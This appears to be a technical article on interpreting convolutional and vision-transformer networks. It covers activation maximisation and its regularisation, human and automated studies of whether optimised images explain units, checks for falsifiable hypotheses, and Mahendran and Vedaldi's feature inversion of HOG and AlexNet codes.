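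Occlusion can only test what is already in a photograph, so someone with only pictures of dumbbells on racks could not use it to discover that the network associates dumbbells with arms. Activation maximisation can reveal a feature that nobody thought to look for, but it doesn't show how much that feature matters in any real photograph.

### Why the images fill with noise

Without any constraint, gradient ascent from noise mostly produces more noise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that the images filled with high-frequency patterns, which change sharply from one pixel to the next. The network responds strongly to these patterns, but they mean nothing to a person. Carefully tuning the step size didn't prevent this. After many steps, traces of what the unit normally detects also tended to appear, but the noise still dominated.

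They say they don't fully understand the cause, but they attribute part of it to layers that skip positions. In AlexNet's first layer, for example, the filters are 11 pixels wide and move four pixels at a time, so three filter positions overlap most columns of pixels, but only two overlap every fourth column. The same is true of rows, so some pixels receive gradients from nine positions and others from only four, in a grid that repeats every four pixels. Pooling layers create grids of their own, and gradient ascent adds all these patterns to the image.

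Tiny changes to many input values can also add up. Suppose a score depends roughly linearly on AlexNet's 154,587 input values, with weights that average 0.01, ignoring their signs. Changing every value by 1/255 of its range, in whichever direction increases the score, raises it by about 6, even if no object appears in the image. Training does little to prevent this, because natural photographs hardly ever contain such a coordinated pattern of changes.

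The same effect makes adversarial perturbations possible, which are changes to an image that a person can't see but that cause the network to give a wrong answer. Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that they could switch a CNN's predicted class to any other class this way. Visualisations and adversarial attacks can follow the same gradient, and Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, use activation maximisation to produce adversarial examples as well. An attack keeps the change as small as possible, whereas a visualisation is useful only if a person can see the change and recognise something in it.

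A network can also confidently assign a class to images that are unrecognisable to people. Nguyen and colleagues produced some in 2015 with a genetic algorithm instead of gradients.

### Smoothing and random shifts

Most papers on activation maximisation since 2013 have proposed some way of suppressing the noise. The simplest is to penalise total variation, a measure of the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image a little after every step has a similar effect. Both methods also weaken real edges because edges, like the noise, are high-frequency patterns. A bilateral filter reduces this problem by blurring less across edges than within areas.

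Mahendran and Vedaldi add a limit on the pixel values. Some networks have no normalisation layers, so making the whole image more intense makes the activations larger, much as in the example with three inputs. The limit prevents the program from raising the activation just by increasing the contrast.

The program can also randomly shift, rotate or resize the image slightly before each step, so a pattern persists only if it raises the activation in many positions. Stripes that repeat every four pixels may raise it when they line up with the filters and lower it after a shift of two pixels, so the effects cancel out over many steps. An eye or a wheel still raises the activation after such a shift. When Mahendran and Vedaldi maximised AlexNet's score for "tree frog", shifts of up to seven pixels gave larger and crisper structures.

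### Changing waves instead of pixels

Any image is equivalent to a sum of waves, from coarse ones that span the whole picture to fine ones that alternate between neighbouring pixels. In photographs, the coarse waves are usually much stronger. With a Fourier parametrisation, the program adjusts the waves instead of the pixels, after rescaling the waves so that all frequencies are equally strong in typical photographs.

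This favours coarse patterns. Suppose the program stores one number per wave and multiplies it by 1/f to build the image, where f is the wave's frequency. The gradient for that number also contains the factor 1/f, so one step of plain gradient ascent changes the wave by 1/f² times as much as it would if the program adjusted pixels. If one wave has ten times the frequency of another, its change is reduced a hundred times as much.

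The rescaling doesn't change the objective, so the same images still score highest. In principle it changes only the path the search takes, but with many local optima, that path can determine which image the program produces. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert couldn't tell whether the method only speeds up the search or also leads it to different images. They did find that it reduced high-frequency patterns even without any other remedy.

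Their standard recipe combines this with a separate correction for correlated colours and with random transformations. Each image takes 2,560 steps. Before each step, the program shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, resizes it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. The combination is a sensible default for CNNs because none of its parts contains information about what objects look like, so if a dumbbell appears with an arm, the arm must come from the network.

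### Learned generators and fixed magnitudes

A generator is a second network that has learned to turn a short list of numbers into a realistic picture. The program can adjust that list instead of the pixels, which limits the search to pictures the generator can make. According to *Feature Visualization*, learned priors such as this one give the most photorealistic results, but it may be unclear what came from the network under study and what came from the prior. For instance, if the generator learned from photographs of people holding dumbbells, any arms in the result might come from the generator.

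*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduced MACO, which builds the image from waves and doesn't use a generator. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests lie. MACO keeps the magnitudes fixed and changes only the phases. This prevents high-frequency noise from dominating the image, because the fine waves can't become stronger than they were at the start.

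Realistic magnitudes are not enough to make a realistic picture. With random phases, the magnitudes of a typical photograph produce something like a cloudy texture. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis that includes MACO, therefore overstates the effect of the fixed magnitudes when it credits them with keeping the results in the space of natural images. MACO does have an advantage over a generator, because it rules out the worst noise without importing any knowledge of particular objects.

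### Vision transformers

The remedies were developed mainly for CNNs, and vision transformers are harder to visualise. A typical vision transformer divides a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. From the first layer on, each patch can draw on information from all the others. A unit deep in a CNN also covers much of the picture, but in a CNN the area covered grows gradually from layer to layer.

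Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, overcame some of the obstacles to visualising vision transformers. The images they produced progressed from abstract patterns in early layers to recognisable objects in late ones, as in CNNs. The transformers' predictions depended much less on high-frequency information than CNNs' predictions did. In models trained on images with text, such as CLIP, units responded more to concepts than to particular visual features.

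*From Colors to Classes* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about the layers without optimising any images. It labelled units with words and found mostly colours and patterns in early layers and objects in late ones. Finding the same order with a different method makes it more believable. This order wasn't guaranteed, because a transformer's design allows even its early layers to combine distant parts of a picture.

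Zhu and Cangelosi apply the same activation maximisation procedure to CNNs and transformers, including their intermediate layers. They present the use of intermediate layers as a departure from most earlier work, which seems doubtful because Erhan and colleagues and *Feature Visualization* also visualised them.

Good pictures are still difficult to get. In the MACO paper's human study, a vision transformer was harder to interpret than either of two CNNs. *VITAL* (2025) reports that most methods work poorly on transformers and on ConvNeXt, a recent CNN, so the transformer design can't be the only reason. Images from MACO and from the Fourier parametrisation were full of repeated patterns. VITAL's own method guides the optimisation with statistics from real images and produces cleaner pictures, although it also handles complex spatial arrangements poorly. Some of the realism in its pictures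 comes from the real images, which is a weaker form of the problem with using a generator.

The choice of target is also less obvious in a transformer than in a CNN. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) makes this point about Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to highlight the important areas of a photograph. In a CNN, Grad-CAM uses a layer's grid of activations, but a transformer has several candidates, including the patches' lists of numbers and the attention maps, which record how much each patch draws on every other. The same choice arises in activation maximisation, so a description of the method needs to specify which of these was maximised as well as the layer, whereas the layer alone is enough for AlexNet.

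Some researchers use real pictures instead. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) studies features found in vision transformers by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a small number of active parts. In early layers, such a feature often responds to only a few patches, sometimes just one, so the whole photograph is little help in interpreting it. The paper therefore displays the patches that activate each feature most. These can't contain artefacts of optimisation, but the reader again has to work out what they have in common.

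## Checking whether an optimised image explains a unit

An optimised image shows one thing that activates a unit strongly. People who make such images usually hope to learn more from them, namely which new images will activate the unit, and above all which photographs, since those are the network's normal input. To test this, one can ask people to predict activations with and without the images. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation by this comparison:

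usefulness = P(correct prediction | explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

If people are right 80% of the time with the images and 50% of the time without them, the usefulness is 0.3. The merely plausible images that Lipton warned about would score close to zero.

### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first such test on the intermediate layers of a CNN. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel of GoogLeNet and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs activated the channel more. To make the choice as easy as possible, the two photographs came from opposite extremes of the channel's activations. In some trials the 18 reference images were generated with the optimisation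 method in *Feature Visualization*, and in others they were ImageNet photographs.

The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with optimised images and close to 50% without any reference images. With photographs, which the researchers had included only as a simple baseline, they were right 92% of the time, answered almost four seconds faster and felt more confident.

In a second experiment with 23 people, accuracy was 72% with optimised images and 91% with photographs. People who knew CNNs did no better than others. Choosing channels with especially clear optimised images also made little difference, so an unlucky selection of channels doesn't explain the result. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, which is how papers often present a unit, accuracy was 64% with an optimised image and 73% with a photograph.

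Photographs may have an unfair advantage as references when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation is meant to show how units behave on natural inputs. Their answer is good, but the task has another weakness, because someone can match a photograph of a bird to nine other photographs of birds without knowing whether the channel responds to feathers, beaks or the branches behind the birds.

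### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, addressed this weakness with a different task. They took a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each partly covered by a plain 90 × 90 pixel square. In one copy they placed the square where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced it least. Participants chose the copy they thought had the higher activation. For example, if the channel responds to feathers, covering a bird's wing should reduce the activation more than covering the branch it sits on.

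This task should favour optimised images, because they are supposed to isolate the feature that matters. The researchers compared five groups of 50 crowd workers. One group saw optimised images, one saw photographs, and one saw a mixture of the two. A fourth saw photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch, and the fifth saw no reference images.

| Experiment | No reference images | Optimised images | Photographs |
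|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | about 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Second experiment, 18 reference images | not tested | 72% | 91% |
| Second experiment, one reference image | not tested | 64% | 73% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, covered photographs | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |

People were about as accurate with the mixture and the blurred photographs as with the optimised images. Simple rules that use no reference images were nearly as accurate. For example, always choosing the copy that left more of the main object visible was right 63% of the time. Careless crowd workers don't explain the low scores, since two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better.

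The experiment found no sign of the expected advantage of optimised images. It may have missed a small advantage, because the averages have a margin of error of several percentage points and a fixed-size square often covers more than one feature. Accuracy was also higher when the two copies differed more in activation.

*Sparks of Explainability* describes a similar test with 174 participants, in which accuracy depended on both the visualisation method and the network. Better methods can therefore help, but the test used units from the output layer, each of which stands for a named class. Recognising a familiar object is probably easier than working out what a hidden unit responds to.

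### Larger and newer networks

Researchers had developed and tuned these methods mainly on GoogLeNet, so other networks might have given different results. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the two-photograph task again to test 767 units from nine networks with more than 1,900 crowd workers. The networks had 6.8 million to 89 million weights and were trained on 1 million to 400 million images.

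Neither larger networks nor larger training sets made units easier to understand. With photographs as references, accuracy was about 80% for all nine networks, and no network did better than GoogLeNet, the oldest. The project page for *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* overstates this result by claiming that GoogLeNet is more interpretable than the other eight, since most of the differences were not statistically significant.

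Optimised images were less helpful than photographs in every network where the researchers tested both. Each optimised image activated its unit at least as strongly as any photograph in the data set, so weak activation can't be the reason. The researchers did not test optimised images for the two vision transformers. They thought the method of Ghiasi and colleagues amounts to a random search because it works partly by adding large-scale noise. Without the noise, the images became unintelligible.

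Training a network to resist adversarial perturbations did help. A ResNet-50 trained this way scored higher with optimised images than every other network except GoogLeNet. This makes sense if the noise in optimised images and adversarial perturbations have a common cause. Even for this network, photographs were far more helpful than optimised images.

The most damaging result came from a slightly harder version of the task, tried on two networks. The researchers kept the same reference images but took the test photographs from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy fell close to chance with optimised images and also fell sharply with photographs. A unit also passes its moderate activations to the next layer, so an explanation that works only for the photographs that activate it most strongly leaves out most of what the unit does.

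### Replacing the participants with a program

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) automated the task with DreamSim, a network that estimates how similar two images look to people. The program calculates how much more each test photograph resembles the strongly activating references than the weakly activating ones, and chooses the photograph with the larger difference. Suppose the correct photograph has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.4 to the weak ones, while the other has 0.45 and 0.5. The differences are 0.2 and −0.05, so the program chooses correctly. It converts the gap between the two differences into a probability of being right, and a unit's score is the average of this probability over 20 such tasks.

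These scores correlated at 0.80 with human accuracy on individual units, close to the limit of about 0.82 that the researchers estimated from the noise in the human data. More convincingly, they used the program to pick the easiest and hardest units in two networks, then tested those units on 236 people, who found the same units easy and hard.

The researchers then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. GoogLeNet scored highest, and more accurate networks tended to score lower. When they tracked a ResNet-50 during training, its score rose steeply in the first pass through the data and then declined. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as those for colours and shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones. The score was above chance even before training, apparently because many units responded to colour, so a unit can be easy to describe without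 having learned anything.

These main results come from tests that used photographs as references. They show which units people can understand from examples, but they don't show whether newer ways of making optimised images would do better than the one Borowski and colleagues tested.

### Whether optimised images activate the same units as photographs

The human experiments don't explain why optimised images are less helpful. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a reason inside the network in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023). If an image optimised for "cat" shows what the network detects in cats, then in the layers before the last, it should activate many of the same units as a photograph of a cat.

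They tested this on the class units of GoogLeNet, because the correct answer for those is known. In each layer, they measured how strongly the activations for two images were correlated. They scaled the correlations so that two photographs scored 1 on average if they showed the same class and 0 if they showed different classes. For example, if the correlation is 0.5 between two photographs of cats, 0.3 between photographs of a cat and an aeroplane, and 0.32 between an optimised image of a cat and a photograph of one, the optimised image scores (0.32 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1.

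In the first two thirds of the network, the optimised images scored around 0, meaning that a cat photograph was about as similar to an optimised cat as to a photograph of a pizza. The similarity increased only in the last third. Some difference in the early layers would be harmless, since an optimised image can have unusual colours and textures and still show a cat. But the low scores continued into layers that respond to parts of objects.

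Geirhos and colleagues conclude that optimised images do not explain how networks process natural images. Taken literally, this is too strong, because people in the first experiment predicted activations much better with optimised images than without them. The test also covers only one method and only units in the last layer. Still, it gives good reason to distrust any explanation of how a network recognises cats that is based only on optimised images. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that passing the test would not be enough to make a new method trustworthy.

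Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, optimised images for a model that predicts activity in brain scans. For a series of regions in the visual system, the images became larger in scale and more complex in the order neuroscientists would expect. But the images for a region that responds to faces raised its predicted activity about four times as much as a natural photograph of a face did. These images showed roughly what the region responds to, but were poor examples of its normal input.

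Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its optimised images are misleading but it behaves practically the same on photographs.

### What the strongest image leaves open

Even a perfect search would find only the image that activates the unit most. If we know where a function has its maximum and minimum, we usually still know little about its values elsewhere.

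Suppose one unit computes 0.9a + 0.1b and another computes 0.1a + 0.9b, where the inputs a and b are each between 0 and 1. Both units have their highest activation, 1, when both inputs are 1, and their lowest, 0, when both are 0. Their optimised images are therefore identical and can't be used to tell the units apart, even though the first has an activation of 0.9 and the second 0.1 when a is 1 and b is 0.

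Geirhos and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Someone who knows a unit's highest and lowest activations can guess the midpoint for any new image and be wrong by at most half the range. For a unit in an arbitrary neural network, seeing the two extreme images does not guarantee a better guess, or even the ability to tell whether a new image's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. The same holds even if the unit's activation is known to only rise as each input increases. A guarantee requires much stronger knowledge, for instance that the activation changes only slowly as the image changes.

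The optimised image also depends on the limits placed on it. Erhan and colleagues fixed the image's length, and under that limit the two units above would have different optimised images because their weights differ. But real units deep in a network are not linear, so fixing the length doesn't solve the problem in general.

These proofs concern what can be guaranteed for every unit consistent with the two images, including units that no training would produce, so optimised images may still often be informative in practice. Experiments like those above can test whether they are.

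### Units with several meanings

Some units respond strongly to unrelated things. For example, the previous section's varied images for one GoogLeNet unit showed cats, foxes and cars. Researchers call these units polysemantic. A common explanation, known as superposition, is that a network represents more features than it has units, so several features share one unit.

A single optimised image usually shows only one of the patterns a unit responds to. Suppose a unit reaches an activation of 10 for cat faces and 9 for car bonnets. Gradient ascent strengthens whichever pattern the early steps favour, and once fur and eyes have appeared, turning them into a bonnet would first lower the activation. Starting again from different noise may produce the bonnet, but if most starting points lead to cats, even nine attempts can miss it. Looking at the photographs that activate the unit most can miss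 it too, because the top nine may all be cats.

A varied set of optimised images is more likely to show both meanings if the reward for differences between the images has the right strength. If the reward is too weak, all the images may still show cats. In the comparison of nine networks, Zimmermann and colleagues searched for the strongest reward at which every image still activated the unit at least as much as the best photograph did. This sensible rule can still leave out a weaker meaning whose images never activate the unit that much.

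If superposition is the cause, units in wider layers should be easier to interpret, because fewer features have to share each unit. The automated scores did tend to be higher in wider layers, but those layers may also differ in depth and other respects.

Another approach is to use a sparse autoencoder to look for features that combine several units, instead of studying single units. In the human evaluation in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, such features were easier to interpret than single units. Zimmermann and colleagues scored two kinds of sparse autoencoder automatically and found no systematic advantage over the original layer. They describe that analysis as exploratory, and the two studies used different networks and measures, so it remains unclear whether such features are easier to interpret.

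### The demand for falsifiable hypotheses

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that interpretability research relies too much on intuition, which has sometimes led to an illusion of progress. One of their two main examples is research on single neurons. They want researchers to use intuition only as a starting point for clear hypotheses that a test could prove wrong.

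The claim "this unit detects feathers" is hard to disprove, because if the unit also responds to a pine cone, one can say that the cone looks feathery. It is better to predict in advance that the unit's activation will be higher for a photograph with feathers than for a similar one without them in at least 90 of 100 new pairs. The hypothesis fails if this happens in only 60 pairs.

Defenders of optimised images can accept all of this. Borowski and colleagues describe how Olah and others promote studying one network in great detail, as natural scientists would, and making empirical claims that stand until someone falsifies them. On this view, an optimised image only has to suggest a hypothesis, which other tests then check. Geirhos and colleagues likewise recommend the images for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it.

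This defence is sound, and the human experiments don't refute it, because they measured how well people predict activations from the images, not how often the images lead to a good idea. Surprises like the dumbbell with an arm attached make the images worth looking at. But the defence only covers researchers who go on to run the tests, and photographs are easy to find and can suggest hypotheses too.

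*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) says that methods that intervene in a network come closer to the standard that Leavitt and Morcos set. But it adds that a truly falsifiable claim about a fault in a network would need a stable unit of study, predictable effects of interventions and clear criteria for success, and that current methods often don't meet these requirements.

### Four checks, in order

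Suppose an optimised image for a channel in the middle of GoogLeNet is full of feathers. One hypothesis is that the channel detects feathers. The easiest check is to repeat the optimisation from, say, nine different noise images, and then to optimise a varied set of images. If some of the new images show fish scales, the channel may respond to any overlapping, repeated shapes, and the hypothesis should be broadened. If the images have nothing in common, they don't support a specific hypothesis yet.

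The next step is to rank photographs by how strongly they activate the channel. With 50,000 photographs, one should look at the top nine and at some ranked around 500th and 2,500th, which are the 99th and 95th percentiles. If feathers dominate the top nine but not the lower ranks, the description fits only the channel's extreme responses. A shuttlecock or feather duster among the strongest examples would be especially informative because it has feathers but no beak.

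The third check is to predict activations for photographs that were not used to form the hypothesis. One can collect 100 pairs of photographs that are as similar as possible except for the feathers, and write down which photograph in each pair should activate the unit more before running the network. Guessing would give 50 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so 60 would be weak support and 90 strong support. The pairs should include photographs that activate the unit only moderately. To test whether the optimised images helped, a second person can make the same predictions after seeing only the photographs that activate the unit most strongly.

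A channel can pass all three checks without mattering to the network's answers. Borowski and colleagues cite 2018 work by Morcos and others which suggested that easily understood units may be less important than the rest. The last check is to intervene on the channel, which the human experiments did not do. One sets its activations to zero for a set of bird photographs, runs the rest of the network, and records how much the scores for the correct birds fall. Repeating this with ten randomly chosen channels from the same layer shows how large a drop to expect from any such change. Because zero may be an unusual value for the channel, it helps to repeat the test with its average activation instead. If the scores fall much further than for the other channels, the network uses this channel to recognise birds. If they barely move, the channel may still detect feathers, but other channels may carry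 the same information.

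## Recovering an image from CNN features by optimisation

Feature inversion searches for an image that produces the same features at a given layer as a photograph does. This can show which details of the photograph survive up to that layer, without first guessing what individual channels detect.

Williams described how to invert a network by backpropagation in 1986, long before AlexNet, and several groups published similar methods between 1989 and 1999. None of these methods used an image prior. Other researchers recovered pictures from hand-designed descriptors, which are lists of numbers that summarise the edges in an image. Weinzaepfel and colleagues, for example, did this in 2011 by blending patches from a large collection. Mahendran and Vedaldi applied a single method to both descriptors and CNNs, using a prior that contains no information about particular objects.

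They distinguish their method from DeconvNet, which Zeiler and Fergus used in the same paper as their occlusion test. Inversion uses only the photograph's code. DeconvNet traces an activation back to the image, but it also uses the position of the largest input in each max-pooling step, so its pictures may contain details that the layer's own activations had lost.

### The objective

Let x₀ be the photograph and Φ₀ = Φ(x₀) its code. The program looks for the image x that minimises the sum of three terms:

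‖Φ(σx) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + A Σ |xₖ|⁶ + V Σ ((xᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − xᵢ,ⱼ)² + (xᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − xᵢ,ⱼ)²)^(β/2)

The first term is the squared distance between the two codes, divided by the squared length of the target code. If the target is (3, 4), its squared length is 25. A candidate image with the code (3, 3) scores 1/25 = 0.04, and one with the code (0, 0) scores 1. Without the division, a layer with large activations would need different settings from a layer with small ones.

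The second term penalises colour values far from those of the average image. Because the exponent is 6, doubling a value's distance from the average multiplies its penalty by 64. The penalty hardly affects ordinary values but stops the search from reaching impossible ones.

The third term, the total variation penalty, compares each pixel with its neighbours to the right and below. β controls how much more it penalises large differences than small ones. For colour images, the program sums both penalties over the red, green and blue channels.

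The factor σ is the average length of natural images, where length is again the square root of the sum of squared values. The program works on an image x whose length is about 1 and multiplies it by σ before passing it to the network. This scaling matters mostly for the first few layers, whose added constants suit the normal range of colour values.

Mahendran and Vedaldi set A to 2.16 × 10⁸. A is so large because an image of length 1 with 154,587 colour values has a typical value of only 0.0025, whose sixth power is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. They set V to 0.5, 5 or 50, depending on the layer. Their rules of thumb relate each coefficient to the range of values it should allow. Worked backwards, the rules suggest that these settings of V correspond to typical differences between neighbouring pixels of roughly 120, 38 and 12 on a scale of 0 to 255. A V of 0.5 therefore barely restricts the image, while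 a V of 50 smooths it considerably.

### Why the total variation exponent is 2

Total variation normally has an exponent of 1. Suppose the brightness along a row of pixels has to rise by 10. The penalty is the same for a sharp step (10) as for a gradual rise over ten pixels (10 × 1 = 10). With an exponent of 2, the penalty is 10² = 100 for the sharp step and 10 × 1² = 10 for the gradual rise.

With exponent 1, the penalty doesn't depend on how sharply brightness changes, which caused a problem when Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted early layers. Some layers skip positions, so the code fixes the brightness at certain points but constrains the pixels between them much less. The reconstructions had isolated bright or dark spikes at the sampled points.

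To see why, suppose the code requires one pixel to be 10 brighter than a flat background. We can apply the formula with the four adjacent pixels at the background level, and again with them 2.5 above it.

| Exponent | Cost of an isolated spike | Cost with raised neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 47 |
| 2 | 400 | 300 |

An exponent of 1 penalises a spike less than a wider bump, because the spike's edge surrounds only one pixel and the bump's edge is longer. An exponent of 2 penalises the bump less, so the spike spreads out and disappears. An exponent below 1 would better match the statistics of real photographs, which have many flat areas and a few sharp edges, but it would make the spikes worse.

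Mahendran and Vedaldi accepted blurrier edges as a trade-off. Some of the blur in their pictures comes from the prior, so a soft outline does not by itself show that the layer has lost the sharp one. They acknowledge in a footnote to *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* that the penalty at exponent 2 is, strictly speaking, an ordinary quadratic penalty on differences rather than total variation.

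### Gradient descent from noise

The search starts from random noise and uses gradient descent with momentum. At each step, the program multiplies its previous movement by 0.9, subtracts the new gradient times the learning rate, and adds the result to the image. If the gradient stays the same, the steps grow towards ten times their original size, since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the gradient keeps changing sign, successive steps partly cancel. The program takes a few hundred steps at a fixed learning rate, then divides the rate by ten and continues until the image stops changing.

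A two-pixel image shows what such a search can recover. Suppose the representation is the sum of the two values, and the original is (9, 1), so the code is 10. Every pair that adds up to 10 is a pre-image. Without a prior, the gradient is the same for both pixels, so the difference between them never changes. A search that starts at (2, 0) ends at (6, 4), and one that starts at (0, 4) ends at (3, 7). With the total variation penalty, both searches end at (5, 5).

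All three results have exactly the same code as the original, but none of them is the original. The code determines the sum of the pixels, and the noise or the prior determines the difference between them. In a real network, it's much harder to tell which parts of a picture come from which source.

### The comparison on HOG

Mahendran and Vedaldi first tested the method on HOG (histogram of oriented gradients), a hand-designed descriptor. HOG divides a picture into square cells, here 8 pixels wide, and records the strength of the edges in each direction within each cell. It then normalises these values over neighbouring cells, which discards most of the information about contrast.

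Gradient descent requires calculating how the descriptor changes with each pixel, so HOG was rebuilt as a small CNN. Its filters measure changes in brightness in 18 directions, a gate assigns each change to one direction, and a pooling step adds up the results in each cell. The output is numerically indistinguishable from that of a standard HOG program.

They inverted the codes of 100 ImageNet validation photographs. They measured the error as the distance between the reconstruction's code and the original's, divided by the average distance between the codes of the 100 photographs. On this scale, an unrelated photograph would score about 100%.

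| Descriptor | Method | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| HOG | HOGgle | 66.2% |
| HOG | Mahendran and Vedaldi | 28.1% |
| HOG, each edge shared between two directions | Mahendran and Vedaldi | 10.7% |
| Dense SIFT | Mahendran and Vedaldi | 10.9% |

HOGgle, a program by Vondrick and colleagues, was trained to turn HOG codes into pictures. It took two to three seconds per image, while Mahendran and Vedaldi's optimisation method took 60 seconds on the same processor. Vondrick and colleagues had also tried direct optimisation and found it no better than HOGgle. Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute their own success to their choice of prior and their use of exact gradients.

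Dense SIFT, another descriptor based on edge directions, had almost the same error as the modified HOG but gave much more detailed pictures, so a low error did not always mean a detailed picture.

The advantage over HOGgle also depends on measuring the error between codes. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, compared pixels instead. They divided the distance between reconstruction and original by the average distance between test images, which gave 0.63 for Mahendran and Vedaldi's method and 0.61 for HOGgle. They had computed HOG from greyscale pictures but compared the reconstructions with colour ones, and HOG also records little about absolute brightness. A method that uses only the code and a generic prior cannot reliably recover colour or absolute brightness, so its poor score is unsurprising. The 28.1% shows that the method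 matches codes, as it was designed to do.

### The errors on AlexNet

Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted AlexNet's code at each of its 20 stages for the same 100 photographs, which the network had not seen in training. They used a total variation penalty of 0.5 for the first six stages, 5 for the next six and 50 for the last eight. The errors in the table are the ones they reported.

| Layer | Penalty | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU | After pooling | After normalisation |
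|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 10.0% | 11.3% | 21.9% | 20.3% |
| 2 | 0.5, then 5 from pooling | 12.4% | 12.9% | 18.2% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 5 | 14.4% | 15.1% | – | – |
| 4 | 5 | 13.3% | 14.0% | – | – |
| 5 | 50 | 25.7% | 20.1% | 19.0% | – |
| 6 | 50 | 18.6% | 18.7% | – | – |
| 7 | 50 | 17.1% | 15.5% | – | – |
| 8 | 50 | 8.5% | – | – | – |

Mahendran and Vedaldi were somewhat surprised that the errors for AlexNet were no larger than for HOG, because AlexNet is far bigger and its filters are learned. Only four of the 20 AlexNet errors exceed 20%.

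The errors in different rows are hard to compare because the penalty changes. The jump from 14.0% to 25.7% at the fifth layer, for instance, is mostly due to the tenfold stronger penalty. With a penalty of 5 at both stages, the error rises only from 14.0% to 15.4%.

### What the pictures look like

The reconstructions from the first few stages are almost copies of the photograph. They then become blurrier until the sixth layer, where they start to show rearranged parts of the photograph. Some of these parts are still identifiable in reconstructions from the eighth layer, even though that layer is only meant to output class scores.

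One test image was an abstract pattern unlike anything in the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its distinctive features were visible in the reconstructions from every layer. This is good evidence that the deep layers hold visual information beyond the class, because the image had no correct class whose typical appearance could have supplied those features.

The last layer, the eighth, can have the lowest error in the table and one of the least faithful pictures because many different images fit its code. An image has 154,587 colour values, but the search has to match only 1,000 numbers. If the network were linear, one could change the image in at least 153,587 independent ways without changing any of those numbers. AlexNet isn't linear, but the search has a similar freedom, so it can easily find a smooth image that fits the code.

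Matching the 290,400 activations in the first layer requires reproducing nearly every pixel, including sharp edges that the prior penalises. When Mahendran and Vedaldi raised the penalty from 0.5 to 50, the error rose from 10.0% to 40.8% in the first layer but only from 5.3% to 8.5% in the last. A layer that has discarded more of the image can therefore have a lower error.

The scale also differs between layers, because each error is a share of the average distance between codes at that layer. An error of 17% at the seventh layer means the reconstruction's code is much closer to the original's than an unrelated photograph's would be, but the remaining difference may still include something a person would care about. Dosovitskiy and Brox point out that the colours and positions of objects are completely lost in Mahendran and Vedaldi's pictures from the higher layers. A network trained to reconstruct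 photographs recovered both approximately from the same layers, so the codes did contain this information, but the optimisation failed to recover it.

Lipton's claim of high fidelity at "level 6" could refer to the sixth stage or the sixth layer. The errors measured between codes are low for both (12.9% for the stage and 18.6% for the layer), so they don't show which is meant. If fidelity is judged by the pictures instead, the claim fits only the sixth stage.

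### Several images for one code

The program can produce several reconstructions of the same code by starting from different noise, and the differences between them suggest what the layer is invariant to. For a photograph of a flamingo, the reconstructions from the seventh and eighth layers contained several flamingos, or parts of them, at different positions and sizes. These layers apparently record that flamingo parts are present, but not how many there are or exactly where they are.

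The follow-up paper repeated this with VGG-VD-16, a CNN with 13 convolutional layers. Inversions from the second-to-last convolutional layer showed a spoonbill, a wading bird, with its legs in slightly different positions. Inversions from the seventh layer block, which is fully connected, contained multiple copies of the bird or its parts. Inversions of an abstract painting had much the same texture, but differed in the number and direction of the edges and the colours of the patches. The patches were also about 70% larger than in the original, and a monkey's eye in another image came out about 20% larger.

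The pictures could also differ because some searches got stuck in poor local minima. To check this, *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* reports inversions of 24 photographs, each from 24 different starts, for every AlexNet layer. With all but the strongest prior, the 24 errors for a photograph had a standard deviation of about 0.02 or less, so the reconstructions matched the code about equally well. But the strongest prior is the one used for pictures from the fully connected layers, where the reconstructions vary most.

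For those layers, the paper also relies on whether AlexNet gives the reconstruction the same class as the original. With a suitable prior, it did so in more than 80% of cases for most layers, so the remaining mismatch usually doesn't change the classification. This check adds little for the eighth layer, because the class is the one with the highest of the 1,000 scores that the reconstruction was optimised to match.

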